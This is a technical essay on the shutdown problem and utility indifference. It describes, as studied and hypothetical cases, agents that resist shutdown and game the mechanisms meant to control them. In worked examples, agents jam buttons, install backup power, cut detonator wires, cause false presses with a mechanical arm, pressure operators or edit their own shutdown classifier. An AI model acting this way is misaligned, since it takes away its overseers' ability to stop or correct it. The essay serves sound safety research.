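# Specifying the Shutdown Event in an Agent's World Model

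## What indifference to shutdown requires the agent to model

The shutdown problem is to design an artificial agent that stops when the people in charge tell it to, does nothing to prevent or provoke that command, and otherwise does its work competently. One proposed solution, utility indifference, adjusts the agent's goals so that it expects to do equally well whether or not the command comes, and so has nothing to gain by interfering. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) set out the idea, and *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) turned it into a small formal model that later authors have kept returning to.

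An agent calculates with a model of the world, so the adjustment that makes it indifferent to shutdown has to be tied to an event in that model. The real shutdown command is whatever the people in charge do when they want the agent to stop. The designer has to choose a modelled event to represent it, such as a button press or a signal. When the two differ, the agent's indifference applies to the modelled event and not to the real command.

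### Expected utility and the motive to stay on

The agents in this literature have a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome. They choose the action with the highest expected utility, the average of those numbers weighted by each outcome's probability given that action. For example, an action with a 90% chance of an outcome with utility 100, and a 10% chance of one with utility 0, has an expected utility of 90.

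The probabilities come from the agent's world model, which it uses to predict the results of its actions. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, formally define a world model as the possible states of the world, the agent's possible observations and actions, the probability of each starting state, the probability of each next state given the current state and the agent's action, the probability of each observation in each state, and a fixed number of turns. Words like "expects" and "resists" below are shorthand for the results of calculations with these probabilities.

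An agent can pursue most goals better if it is still running. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's line "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" and lists some ways a capable agent could resist shutdown, such as disabling its off-switch, making threats, copying itself to new servers, or blocking access to its power source. To resist shutdown in these ways, the agent needs a world model that includes the shutdown. The paper contrasts such an agent with MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. MuZero almost certainly doesn't know that people could switch it off, and it has no means of stopping them, so what it would prefer makes no difference.

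Thornley proves a theorem about agents that have the knowledge and the means to influence whether their shutdown button is pressed. Such an agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. Suppose it meets six conditions, which include having transitive preferences, planning at least one step ahead, and preferring a higher chance of a better result. Then it will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers the outcome without one, and reliably try to cause a press if it prefers the outcome with one. Utility indifference aims for the narrow case in between, where the agent has no preference either way.

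Researchers dispute how many agents the argument for shutdown resistance covers. *ShutdownMod* (2026), which tests how AI systems respond to shutdown requests, summarizes the theoretical literature as holding that avoiding shutdown helps with almost any goal. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that an agent may have many goals, including respect for human preferences, and that these could outweigh the usefulness of staying on. A request to stop is also evidence that continuing would go badly, which an agent that cares about the result should consider. The conclusion that agents will resist shutdown therefore requires premises about what their goals are and how much weight each has.

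Indifference to shutdown would be useful when the agent's normal goals don't contain enough deference. Soares and colleagues treat those goals as the programmers' first attempt, which may be flawed. A safeguard that works only if the goals already contain enough deference offers little protection against flaws in them.

### The three-step model

In the model of Soares and colleagues, the agent first picks an action a₁. The programmers then either press the shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent receives a single observation o. The designers choose which possible observations count as a button press, and these form a set called Press. Finally, the agent picks a second action a₂, which may be to shut down.

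The model includes a baseline utility, U_N, which scores normal operation, and a shutdown utility, U_S, which scores how well the agent shuts down. Soares and colleagues assume that the programmers can write U_S, but concede that it is hard to say what shutting down consists of.

The obvious way to combine the two, using U_N when no press occurs and U_S when one does, can give the agent a reason to interfere with the button. Suppose an agent analyses a laboratory's data overnight, where finishing the analysis is worth 100 under U_N and a clean shutdown after a press is worth 10 under U_S. If the chance of a press is 30%, leaving the button alone is worth 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 10 = 73. Jamming it reduces utility by 5 but prevents the press, so it is worth 100 − 5 = 95 and the agent jams it. Raising the shutdown utility to 150 creates the opposite problem, because a press is then worth more than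 the finished analysis and the agent has a reason to get somebody to press. Soares and colleagues prove both results in general, and they warn that an agent that cannot reach its own button might do deliberate harm so that the programmers press it.

Their remedy is a compensation term, f, which the agent receives on top of U_S after a press:

U(a₁, o, a₂) = U_N(a₁, o, a₂), if o is not in Press

U(a₁, o, a₂) = U_S(a₁, o, a₂) + f(a₁), if o is in Press

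f(a₁) = E(U_N | o not in Press; a₁) − E(U_S | o in Press; a₁)

Here E( · | · ; a₁) is the expected value under the stated condition, given that the agent has taken a₁. The first term of f gives the agent the value it would have expected if no press had occurred, which removes its reason to prevent a press. The second term subtracts the value the agent expects from shutting down, which removes its reason to cause one.

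For the laboratory agent, f = 100 − 10 = 90, so it gets 100 without a press and 10 + 90 = 100 with one. Jamming the button still lowers its utility by 5 and now has no benefit, so the agent doesn't jam it, whether the chance of a press is 30% or 99%. Adding f also doesn't weaken the shutdown. Because f depends only on the first action, the best second action after a press is the one that U_S ranks highest.

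Soares and colleagues show from the formula that the value of any first action a₁ equals E(U_N | o not in Press; a₁). Until it makes its observation, the agent therefore behaves exactly like an agent that maximises U_N and believes the button will not be pressed.

The compensation has to be based on the right period. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a cruder version, which compensates the agent on shutdown with whatever it would expect to receive once it has reached the state where people can press the button. Such an agent may still gain by avoiding that state altogether. The paper suggests instead giving the agent what it would expect to receive if it avoided shutdown, which is close to what f does.

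A correcting term of this kind also has a theoretical drawback. According to Thornley, it violates the condition that an agent's preference between two prospects should not depend on which other prospects are available. He still thinks the approach shows some promise.

### A command outside the modelled event

Every quantity in f refers to Press. Suppose the laboratory's operators can also stop the agent by cutting its power remotely. On a night when nobody presses the button, there is a 20% chance that they will cut the power. The agent's world model predicts this correctly, but the modelled event leaves out the power cut because the designers thought only of the button.

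If the cut comes, the agent gets neither finished work nor compensation, so the outcome is worth 0. Allowing the possibility of a cut has an expected value of 0.8 × 100 = 80. Installing a backup supply subtracts 5 from the 100 and leaves 95, so the agent resists the cut.

Including the remote cut in the modelled event reverses the agent's choice. Given that neither a press nor a cut occurs, the agent expects a utility of 100 if it leaves the power supply alone and 95 if it installs the backup, so it allows the cut. The figures below assume that a shutdown through either route has a utility of 10 under U_S and that resisting lowers U_N.

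| Modelled event | Agent's action | Compensation term f | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button only | Allow the cut | 70 | 80 |
| Button only | Resist the cut | 85 | 95 |
| Button or remote cut | Allow the cut | 90 | 100 |
| Button or remote cut | Resist the cut | 85 | 95 |

In the first row, f has fallen from 90 to 70, so a button press is worth 10 + 70 = 80, the same as no press. The method makes the agent indifferent to the button, as designed, but the agent still fights the power cut. This result is not specific to these numbers. If an unmodelled cut has probability q, the agent resists whenever resisting lowers its utility by less than q × 100. If the shutdown event includes the cut, the agent won't give up any utility to resist it.

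A missed press is a real command that the modelled event leaves out. The harm depends on the kind of command. A power cut stops the agent unless the agent blocks it, so the danger is that the agent will resist beforehand. If the operators shout "stop" and the modelled event doesn't cover shouting, the agent carries on with U_N and may not need to resist. The danger in the power cut case also depends on what the agent knows. If its world model contained no remote cut, the agent would be in MuZero's position and would take no precautions. The danger arises when the model is rich enough to predict a command but the event is too narrow to include it, so better prediction can make a badly specified event more dangerous.

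### When the event fires without a command

The opposite error is a false press, in which the modelled event occurs without a real command. Suppose a faulty sensor registers a press on 20% of the nights when nobody has touched the button. On those nights the agent shuts down and the laboratory has no analysis in the morning. The agent would not give up even 1 unit to repair the sensor, because it values a night with a false press at 100 too. If stopping halfway is harmless, the operators lose only work, and they can start the job again.

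A missed press can mean losing control of the agent, so a designer in doubt has some reason to define the event broadly. But if the event covers any loss of power, the agent plans as though the power never fails, and it will not pay for a battery against ordinary blackouts. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes indifference as a property that a designer creates towards chosen nodes in the agent's world model. It mentions the extreme case, in which deleting every source of utility guarantees indifference but leaves the agent with no connection to its task. False presses also stop being a minor problem if the agent has a reason to cause them, and Soares and colleagues found that their formula can give it one when it expects bad news.

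Soares and colleagues show that, even with a well-specified shutdown event, their agent would not accept any loss of U_N to ensure that machines or programs it builds also obey shutdown commands. *Human Control* (2023) proves that utility indifference secures a weak form of obedience, but only under several assumptions. One is that an agent pursuing its ordinary reward as if no shutdown instruction were coming would still leave the human watchful and able to stop both it and any agents it has created. Another is that the agent assigns every possible instruction a nonzero probability in advance.

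### Four questions about any modelled event

The laboratory example went wrong in its list of what counted as a command. Other designs fail elsewhere, and four questions help find where.

1. What does the event refer to? The designers could have meant the movement of the button, the loss of power, or the operators' decision to stop the agent. Thorstad, for one, replaces the button with a more general shutdown request, which may arrive by button or otherwise. The world model limits the choice. Armstrong and O'Rourke define an event by an indicator, a function that gives each complete history of observations and actions a number from 0 to 1, the probability that the event happened in that history. Events that the model cannot tell apart share one indicator. An agent whose model cannot separate a press by an operator from a press by a falling book will treat both as the command.

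2. Who or what classifies something as the event? Programmers can write a list in advance, a circuit can do the sorting, a person can judge, or the agent can rely on categories it has learned. Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, takes for granted that the sensors "do what they say they do" and leaves the fooling of sensors out of scope. That assumption carries a lot of weight.

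3. Where does the event sit in the chain of causes? A decision leads to a press, the press closes a contact, the contact sends a signal, and a program reads it. If the event is the reading, any earlier link can break and produce a missed press. Holtman simulated an agent that runs a car factory, is indifferent to its stop button, and can disable it. When disabling the button cost 1% of one time step's production, the agent left it alone. When it cost nothing, disabling and leaving alone were equally good. When disabling or pressing the button raised production by 1%, the agent did one or the other.

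4. Does the event survive changes in the agent's model? Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the agent knows the true world model, and they require the calculation to use the agent's own estimate wherever the two differ. An agent that learns will revise its estimate. The laboratory agent might start with a variable for the button and end with a model made of circuits and voltages, and its compensation term would then refer to something that the new model does not contain.

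## A random physical event as the trigger: Armstrong's 2010 proposal

The earliest design defines the event without reference to a button press or human decision. Armstrong imagines an AI whose motives nobody fully understands and a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy the AI if it turns against people. A capable AI would take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person, and Armstrong wants to remove its reason for doing so.

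Armstrong puts a random event X, such as a quantum measurement, between the detonator and the explosives. With probability p, X = 1 and the explosives go off. Otherwise, X = 0 and nothing happens. The designers set p close to 1 and adjust the utility function so that the AI values both results equally.

An earlier forum post by Armstrong, *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, gives a small example. An AI that decides to defect can either take control of the person first, which fails 2% of the time, or ignore the person, which is simpler and fails 1% of the time. Suppose that taking over is worth 100, that failure and destruction are worth 0, and that p, the probability that the explosives work, is 90%. Ignoring the person is then worth 0.99 × 0.1 × 100 = 9.9, while controlling them is worth 98. If destruction is also worth 100, ignoring the person is worth 99 and becomes the better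 plan. The AI then leaves the detonator alone, and when the person presses it, the explosives work 90% of the time.

None of this discourages the AI from defecting. Armstrong acknowledged this when answering readers in *Utility indifference 2010 by FHI researcher*, a forum discussion of his report. The AI treats the detonator as an "inert lump", so it may go after nuclear missiles first and deal with the person by the explosives later. For designers who also want a deterrent, he suggested adding a separate set of explosives to which the AI is not indifferent.

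### Matching worlds by their history

The small case has one way to take over and one way to be destroyed. A real agent faces a vast number of each, so its designers need a rule for which to set equal to which. Armstrong considers all possible worlds, where a world is a complete course of events. He groups the worlds in which X takes place into classes, with two worlds in the same class, E, if they have the same history up to X. Each class splits into E1, where X = 1, and E0, where X = 0.

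Let u be the agent's original utility, and let U(E1) and U(E0) be its averages over the two halves, weighted by probability. The new utility v is:

v(ω) = u(ω), if X does not take place in world ω, or if ω is in E0

v(ω) = u(ω) − U(E1) + U(E0), if ω is in E1

Suppose that continuing to run is worth 10, destruction is worth 0, and X = 1 always leads to destruction. A destroyed world then gets 0 − 0 + 10 = 10. If the agent's work had been going badly before X, so that continuing to run was worth only 4, a destroyed world with that history would get 4. Nothing the agent can learn before X rules out one half of a class and leaves the other, so Armstrong can prove that the agent's decisions up to that point do not depend on p.

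The shift serves the same purpose as the compensation term in the later model of Soares and colleagues, but Armstrong's proposal has only one utility function. The agent needs no shutdown utility because the explosives stop it.

### Why a quantum measurement

Armstrong's mathematics allows X to be any uncertain event, including a coin toss or a future stock price. He recommends a quantum measurement, or failing that a coin toss in a chaotic environment, partly because the probability of the outcome stays fixed. An agent that watches an ordinary coin closely enough may work out how it will land. If X is uncertain only because the designers don't know it, like the contents of a sealed envelope, the agent can find out by looking.

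His other reason is that U(E0) can become undefined. It is a sum of utilities weighted by probability, divided by the total probability of E0. If the agent becomes certain beforehand that X will be 1, both the sum and the total are zero. The rule then adjusts the utilities of the worlds that are about to happen by zero divided by zero, and what the agent does next depends on how the programmers handled the error.

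The same problem explains why Armstrong doesn't make the explosives reliable. *AI indifference through utility manipulation* argues that "act as if there were no explosives" is a complex instruction, while "treat X = 1 like X = 0" is a simple one, provided both results can occur. This leaves a built-in chance of 1 − p that a real command does nothing, which the designers can make tiny but not zero.

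A reader of the post raised an objection that gives a further reason to care about the choice of event. Suppose an agent is indifferent to whether somebody kills it at midnight. It buys a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of gaining 99 and a 99% chance of losing 1, which is worth 0 on average, and arranges for somebody to kill it if the ticket loses. It then survives only if it wins, so if indifference gives death the same value as survival, the plan looks worth 99.

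Armstrong replied that his event is the measurement, not the killing. The agent can arrange to set off the detonator after a losing ticket, but X = 1 and X = 0 then both follow a lost lottery and are both worth −1, so the ticket is still worth 0. He allowed an exception for an agent that could manipulate the probabilities of quantum events, an ability he considered "superscience".

With a physical event as the trigger, the designers also have less to define. When a reader of *Utility indifference 2010 by FHI researcher* pointed out how hard it is to define a specific person, or what counts as that person blowing up the AI, Armstrong answered that he needed to define neither and only had to pick out one measurement in one apparatus.

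### Between the measurement and the blast

That simplicity has a drawback, because people care about the explosion but the agent's indifference covers only the measurement. The example above assumed that X = 1 always leads to destruction. In practice, a signal has to travel from the detector to the charges, and a fast enough agent might cut the wire first.

E1 then contains worlds where the blast destroys the agent, worth 0 under u, and worlds where the agent stops the blast, worth 10. These worlds share a history up to X, so the rule shifts their utilities by the same amount. If the agent assigns probability d to a blast following X = 1, then U(E1) = 10 × (1 − d) and the shift is 10 − U(E1) = 10d.

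| Chance d that a blast follows X = 1 | Shift | Value if the blast happens | Value if the agent stops it | Average over X = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9.9 | 9.9 | 19.9 | 10 |
| 50% | 5 | 5 | 15 | 10 |
| 1% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10.1 | 10 |

The average always matches the 10 that the agent gets when X = 0, so the theorem holds. But stopping the blast is always worth 10 more than not stopping it, as it was under u. Once X = 1 has occurred, the agent has its full original motive to save itself. Armstrong's theorem doesn't apply to this interval because it covers the agent's decisions only "up until X".

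How much this matters depends on the hardware. If the charges fire a microsecond after the measurement, the agent may have no time to act. It also has no reason to cut the wire in advance, because the values of X = 1 and X = 0 would still be equal and the effort would gain it nothing. But for the same reason, it has no motive to protect the wire. If the copper is worth 0.1 to its work, it takes the copper, and the next command triggers a measurement but no explosion.

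Armstrong asks the designers to ensure that X causes detonation with very high probability, without elaborating. *Human Control* calls its own premise of this kind a "bridging assumption".

A later method removes the agent's incentive to prevent the blast during this interval. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the agent the same constant reward, c, in every world where the event happens, and prove that it then behaves as if it believed the event impossible. A blast and a prevented blast are both worth c, so the agent gains nothing by cutting the wire. It also gains nothing by doing anything else in that interval, such as closing a valve it has opened. That may be acceptable with explosives, but a machine that people want to stop in an orderly way needs some reason to do so.

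Their proof requires an "unriggable" event, one whose probability the agent cannot affect. A measurement that runs only when somebody uses the detonator doesn't qualify, because the agent can influence whether anybody uses it. One solution would be to run a measurement every day, keep the result hidden, and let it determine whether the detonator works that day.

### Planning for the day the explosives fail

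Both methods make the agent plan for the case where X = 0. If the measurement follows a press, X = 0 means that somebody has just tried to destroy the agent and failed, and will probably try something else. A reader of *AI indifference through utility manipulation* objected that the observer might call the power plant or push another button, so the AI would still hide its intentions until it could survive every countermeasure. Armstrong conceded that the explosives might make little difference to the outcome, but he hoped that the AI would deal with the other countermeasures first and so give people time.

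*Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*, a later forum post, reaches the same conclusion for a button that a rare random event can override. People whose button fails may use bombs instead, so the agent prefers policies that prevent this, such as psychological manipulation. The post describes telling people not to use bombs as brittle and unrealistic.

A numerical example shows how this undoes Armstrong's original aim. Suppose an undisturbed agent has an expected utility of 10. If the explosives fail, the operators cut its power 60% of the time, which makes U(E0) equal to 4. The rule then values X = 1 at 4 as well. The agent is indifferent to the measurement, but a press lowers its expected utility by 6 whatever the measurement shows. It would give up almost 6 to prevent a press that it knew was coming, so it again has a reason to target the person with the detonator.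 Armstrong's small case avoids this because there an AI that survives the measurement is already in control.

Planning for X = 0 distorts other choices too. Armstrong explained that a reward promised for X = 0 counts in the agent's utility even if X turns out to be 1, while a reward promised for X = 1 doesn't count at all. The agent would stake everything it owns on X = 0, even at a million to one against, and take no precautions for what happens after it is destroyed. A reader of *Utility indifference 2010 by FHI researcher* pointed out that nobody could let such an AI run an unstable nuclear reactor, because the button would become too dangerous to push. Armstrong agreed, and called the scheme "nothing like a complete solution".

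### Who sorts the worlds

The rule requires sorting all possible worlds into classes by their history up to X, which Armstrong admits humans are unlikely to be able to do. The AI would be much better at it, but he calls delegating the task to the AI potentially dangerous, especially as it would be improving itself and its view of the world at the time.

Armstrong's first, cruder idea was to apply a single shift to all worlds with X = 1, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that new information could break the indifference. Armstrong illustrated this flaw in the comments on his post with an AI that may or may not have a backup copy. The four worlds below are equally likely in his example.

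| World | Original utility u | One shift for all | Separate shift for each class |
|---|---|---|---|
| No backup, X = 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| No backup, X = 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Backup, X = 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Backup, X = 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

With a single shift, the AI is indifferent while it doesn't know whether it has a backup. If it learns it has none, it prefers survival by 2 to 1, and if it learns it has one, it prefers the explosion by 3 to 2. Separate shifts leave it indifferent in both cases.

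Armstrong's lemma is meant to make the sorting easier. If the agent has the correct shift for every class, the averages for X = 1 and X = 0 also agree over any group of classes. Armstrong concludes that an agent that cannot yet tell two classes apart can use one joint shift for both and refine it later without making its earlier totals wrong. He adds that people with a cruder version of the AI's utility can check that the averages agree, in as much detail as they can distinguish the worlds.

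The check can pass even when the agent isn't indifferent in every class. In the single-shift column, the average is 2 for both X = 1 and X = 0, so an auditor who doesn't know about backups finds nothing wrong. The lemma shows that indifference in every class makes the overall averages equal, but an auditor needs the converse, which the lemma doesn't establish.

Refinement works if v is defined by the fine classes from the start and the joint shift is only the agent's estimate of it. If the agent maximises the joint shift itself, replacing it changes the agent's goals. Armstrong argued in the comments that an agent whose utility function changes with each new piece of information can be led through a series of trades that leave it steadily worse off, and that a self-improving AI would get rid of such a function. The AI might also avoid information to protect its current goals. So somebody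 still has to write the fine classes into the utility function, in terms that may no longer apply if the agent changes its categories.

Applying the rule to v changes nothing, because the averages already agree. Armstrong therefore expects an AI that rewrites itself to move from one indifferent utility function to another, unless something penalises indifference, such as another agent that threatens to blow up indifferent AIs. He also notes that the AI might raise the value of defecting in worlds where X never happens, which the rule does not adjust.

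The lemma's proof also requires p to be the same in every class. Suppose an agent's work is equally likely to be going well, worth 10, or badly, worth 0, and each class has its correct shift. If a measurement gives X = 1 90% of the time in both cases, the average value is 5 whether X is 1 or 0. Suppose instead that a person presses a button 50% of the time when the work is going well and 90% of the time when it is going badly. The average value is then about 3.6 in worlds with a press and about 8.3 in worlds without one. The agent is still indifferent within each class, but the joint shift and the audit both fail because the person presses more often when the work is going badly.

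## A list of observations as the button press: Soares and colleagues' model

Armstrong's event is a measurement inside an apparatus. Soares and colleagues instead define a press as having occurred exactly when the observation the agent receives belongs to the set Press.

In the simplest version of their model, the set O of all possible observations has two members, one for a press and one for no press. In another version, the agent also sees the result of a coin toss, so O has four members. Press contains the two in which the button is pressed, one with heads and one with tails.

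This definition simplifies the designers' work. The agent doesn't need a concept of a finger, an operator or a wish to stop the machine, and once it has its observation it can't be unsure whether a press has occurred. But the operator's intention then has no bearing on what counts as a press. If a falling book pushes the button, the agent receives an observation in Press and shuts down. If the wire behind the button has come loose, the agent receives an observation outside Press even when an operator pushes the button.

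The list also has to be complete. An agent with one button sensor and ten other on-off sensors can receive 2,048 different observations, and half of them belong in Press. Instead of writing out 1,024 entries, the designers would write a rule such as "the first sensor is on". That rule is a small program, and a capable agent may be able to change it.

### The coin and the arm

Even with a flawless list, the agent can have a reason to cause a press. Under the compensation formula, the value of a first action a₁ is E(U_N | o not in Press; a₁), the average baseline utility over the cases without a press. An action can raise that average by improving those cases, or by causing a press in the bad ones, which removes them from the average.

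Soares and colleagues illustrate this with a coin that gives the agent 10 under U_N if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent only watches and nobody presses the button, its action is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. The agent could instead build a mechanical arm that presses the button when the coin lands tails. If no press occurs, the coin must have landed heads, so building the arm is worth 10. The coin still lands tails half the time, but the agent then shuts down and the compensation term raises its utility to the 10 it expected without a press.

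The agent would give up almost 5 units to build the arm. Long shots make the effect worse. If the agent bets everything on a one-in-a-million jackpot and builds an arm that presses the button after every losing ticket, the jackpot looks certain.

If somebody has already installed an arm that presses the button when the coin lands heads, the agent also gains by removing it. Soares and colleagues extend this to people. If the operators tend to stop the agent just when it receives what it counts as very good news, it has an incentive to change the operators. If the agent can't reach its own button, it once again has an incentive to do harm so that people press it, now after every disappointing result.

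The list is correct in all of these cases. When the arm pushes the button, the agent receives an observation that the designers rightly put in Press. But nobody has given a command, so the agent has caused a false press.

Holding the probability of a press constant doesn't help. The entry on utility indifference in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, considers an agent that calculates as if a press always had a 25% chance. Suppose an asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting Earth, and the agent takes control of the button and commits to pressing it if and only if the asteroid hits. Because the agent still assigns a press a 25% chance, it now calculates a 25% chance of impact. The entry compares the button to an "outcome pump", because the agent treats it as a way to make bad events less likely.

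### What "not in Press" could mean

Soares and colleagues suspected that counterfactual reasoning might fix the problem. The agent would ask what would have happened without a press, instead of looking only at the cases where no press occurs. They left the details to future work, and readers took up the suggestion in the online discussion of the paper. One of them proposed calculating the compensation separately for each observation:

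U(a₁, o, a₂) = U_N(a₁, o, a₂), if o is not in Press

U(a₁, o, a₂) = U_S(a₁, o, a₂) + max U_N(a₁, o, b) − max U_S(a₁, o, b), if o is in Press

Each maximum is over the possible second actions b. After a press, the agent gets the best baseline utility it could have reached from the observation it actually made. If that observation includes tails, the compensation is calculated given tails.

| Plan and result | Soares and colleagues' compensation | Compensation for each observation |
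|---|---|---|
| Watch, heads | 10 | 10 |
| Watch, tails | 0 | 0 |
| Average for watching | 5 | 5 |
| Arm, heads, no press | 10 | 10 |
| Arm, tails, press | 10 | 0 |
| Average for the arm | 10 | 5 |

According to another reader, Soares and colleagues make the agent indifferent to an event, because its average value over the observations in Press equals its average value over all the others. The new formula instead makes the agent indifferent to how any single observation is classified, because it expects the same value whether or not that observation counts as a press.

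An agent of the new kind can still care a great deal whether somebody pushes the button. Suppose finishing the laboratory analysis is worth 100, and operators who push the button and see the agent carry on cut its power 60% of the time. The best baseline utility after a push is then 40. The compensation is based on that figure, so the agent loses 60 whenever somebody pushes the button, which gives it a reason to stop people from pushing it. Armstrong's explosives had the same weakness.

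The reader who drew the distinction also wanted the agent to care about being able to shut down. In that reader's version, the agent chooses its first action as if every observation had a fixed chance p of counting as a press. Suppose the agent is writing software for a crane. Without a stop function, the software is worth 100 under U_N and 0 under U_S. With one, it is worth 99 and 10. Soares and colleagues' agent leaves the function out because the software is then worth 1 more under U_N. If p is 30%, leaving it out is worth 0.7 × 100 = 70 and including it is worth 0.7 × 99 + 0.3 × 10 = 72.3, so the reader's agent includes it.

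The result depends on the scale of the two utilities. If the stop function lowers the baseline figure to 90, including it is worth only 66, so the agent leaves it out. The same reader worried about an AI that considers it crucial to take over the world and builds an army of machines to do so, because larger stakes under U_N more easily outweigh U_S. Scaling up U_S would make it dominate small decisions, so the reader suggested a U_S that penalises large failures to stop more heavily than small ones.

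Both formulas require the agent to value an observation that is in Press as though it were not. A participant in the discussion asked what that could mean. Perhaps whoever wrote the list had written a different one. There are at least two other possibilities, and the laboratory example shows how they differ:

- *A different list.* The operators push the button and the agent registers the push, but this observation isn't in Press. The agent carries on, the operators see that it has ignored them, and its prospects are worth 40.
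- *A different signal.* The operators push the button, but the button sensor reads "not pressed". The agent again carries on in front of operators who wanted it to stop, and its prospects are again worth 40.
- *Different behaviour.* The operators never push the button. The agent finishes its work and gets 100.

Only the last of these fully compensates the agent for a press, but it requires a model of why people push buttons, which a list of observations was supposed to make unnecessary.

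The participant who asked the question tentatively suggested a random process that sometimes erases part of the list. "Not in Press" would then describe something that can happen. The drawback would be a small chance that the agent ignores a real command, which Armstrong also accepted for his explosives.

### Splitting the observation

A reply in the discussion chose the signal. It split each observation into the variables P, which is either "pressed" or "not pressed", and R, which covers everything else the agent observes. It then applied an intervention, do(), to P alone. To calculate do(P = not pressed), the agent takes its world model from before the observation, sets P to "not pressed", and works out what follows. The effects of P may change, but its causes, such as the operator's finger, stay as they were.

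U(a₁, (p, r), a₂) = U_N(a₁, (p, r), a₂) + E(U_S | do(P = pressed); a₁), if p is "not pressed"

U(a₁, (p, r), a₂) = U_S(a₁, (p, r), a₂) + E(U_N | do(P = not pressed); a₁), if p is "pressed"

The intervention is meant to cut the link between the coin and the button. When the intervention sets P to "not pressed", the coin lands heads half the time whether or not the agent has built the arm, so E(U_N | do(P = not pressed)) is 5 in both cases.

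As written, the formula still rewards the agent for having the arm. The agent gets 10 on heads. On tails, the arm presses the button and the agent gets the average of 5 instead of 0. The baseline part of its utility is therefore 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5 with the arm and 5 without it. The participants in the discussion didn't mention this problem. The formula for each observation avoids it because its compensation keeps the coin at tails.

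Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor's proposal, reported in Arbital's entry, avoids the problem in another way. Their agent uses do() in both branches and looks for an action that is still best when it assumes the probability of a press that the action produces. Watching and building the arm are then both worth 5 in the branch without a press. According to the entry, such an agent might still misbehave, because it ignores the true correlation between the button and everything else and so may give the actual world a probability close to zero. For example, it might see three operators leaning on the button and still plan for a world where P reads "not pressed".

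### A deal that exploits the split

The participant who had asked about the meaning of "not in Press" also proposed a deal to test the answer. Somebody offers to take 1 unit of baseline utility from the agent now and give it 2 units later if a certain condition holds. The operators will push the button whatever the agent does, the sensor will work, and the deal does not affect U_S. An agent that accepts will lose 1 unit and get nothing back.

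Suppose the condition is that the operators don't push the button. The agent sets P to "not pressed" and works out the consequences. The push is a cause of P, so setting P doesn't change it. The condition fails, the agent calculates −1, and it refuses.

Suppose instead the condition is that P is "not pressed". The agent sets P by hand as before, and this time the condition holds. The agent calculates −1 + 2 = +1 and accepts. The discussion called this blackmail, although there is no threat. The other party only has to promise a benefit in a world that the agent's utility function counts but that never occurs.

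The three meanings of "not in Press" fail on different deals. The table shows what the agent calculates if it accepts.

| What the agent imagines | Pays if operators don't push | Pays if P reads "not pressed" | Pays if the observation isn't in Press |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different list | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| A different signal | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Different behaviour | +1 | +1 | +1 |

The entries not worked through in the discussion follow in the same way. The last column is +1 throughout. However the agent imagines "not in Press", it imagines that its observation is not in Press, so it always expects to win a bet on that.

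The danger depends on who can see the event. Defining the event by the signal leaves fewer people able to offer the bad deal than defining it by the operators' behaviour, because few people can read a variable inside the agent's software, while anybody can watch an operator push a button. The problem can also arise without a swindler. If a laboratory's accounting program credits the agent's project whenever the log shows no press, the agent will overvalue that credit.

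### A button reading that causes nothing

The reply that proposed the split conceded the point and suggested stopping P from causing anything else in the model. The agent would then act as if nobody could base a payment on P. In its model, setting P by hand would not change the payment, so it would refuse the deal. The reply called this difficult to set up and "horribly hacky".

One difficulty is that P does have effects. Suppose the same signal that stops the agent also closes the laboratory's gas valve. If P causes nothing in the agent's model, something else in the model must cause the valve to close, most obviously the operator's finger pushing the button. The model's predictions will usually be right, since a push normally comes with a signal. They will be wrong when a loose wire or faulty sensor leads to a missed or false press.

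The agent's own response to P is a further problem. An agent that reads "pressed" stops and one that reads "not pressed" carries on, so P affects the world at least through the agent's actions. Somebody could then offer the agent a bet that costs 1 unit and pays 2 if it is still running at noon. With P set to "not pressed", the agent predicts that it will still be running, expects to gain 1 unit, and accepts. But ordinary work has the same structure as this bet. Ordering chemicals today for an experiment tomorrow also costs something now and is useful only if the agent keeps running, and utility indifference is supposed to make the agent plan its work as if it will.

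There may be no complete repair. *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* claims to prove that no agent can robustly and coherently meet two conditions. One is a weak form of indifference to an event such as shutdown, which the paper considers necessary for robust indifference. The other is that the agent bets sanely when choosing between actions that leave the event equally likely. The deal is such a choice, because the operators push the button whether or not the agent accepts. If the proof holds, changing how the model represents P can affect which bad bets the agent takes, but cannot make the agent meet both conditions robustly and coherently.

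### Agents that redefine the event

So far, the list itself has stayed the same. Soares and colleagues don't discuss an agent that can change which observations count as Press, so what follows is an inference from their formula, not one of their results.

In the coin example, with no arm and nobody near the button, the agent can edit the rule that sorts its observations so that tails counts as a press. Whether it gains from this depends on what "Press" means in its utility function.

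Suppose "Press" means whatever the classifier outputs when the observation arrives. After the edit, tails counts as a press and only heads does not. Editing the rule is worth 10, while leaving it alone is worth 5. The agent gains as much as it did from the arm, and changing a line of code may be much easier than building a machine.

Now suppose the agent's current utility function contains the original list. The agent judges every plan by that function, including a plan to change its own code. Tails with an untouched button isn't on the original list, so it is worth 0 however the edited rule classifies it. The edit is worth 5, the same as watching, so the agent has no reason to make it. It still builds the arm, because an arm produces an observation that is on the list.

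| Compensation | Meaning of "Press" | Watch | Build the arm | Edit the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares and colleagues | Whatever the classifier outputs | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Soares and colleagues | The list in the current utility function | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Separate for each observation | Either | 5 | 5 | 5 |

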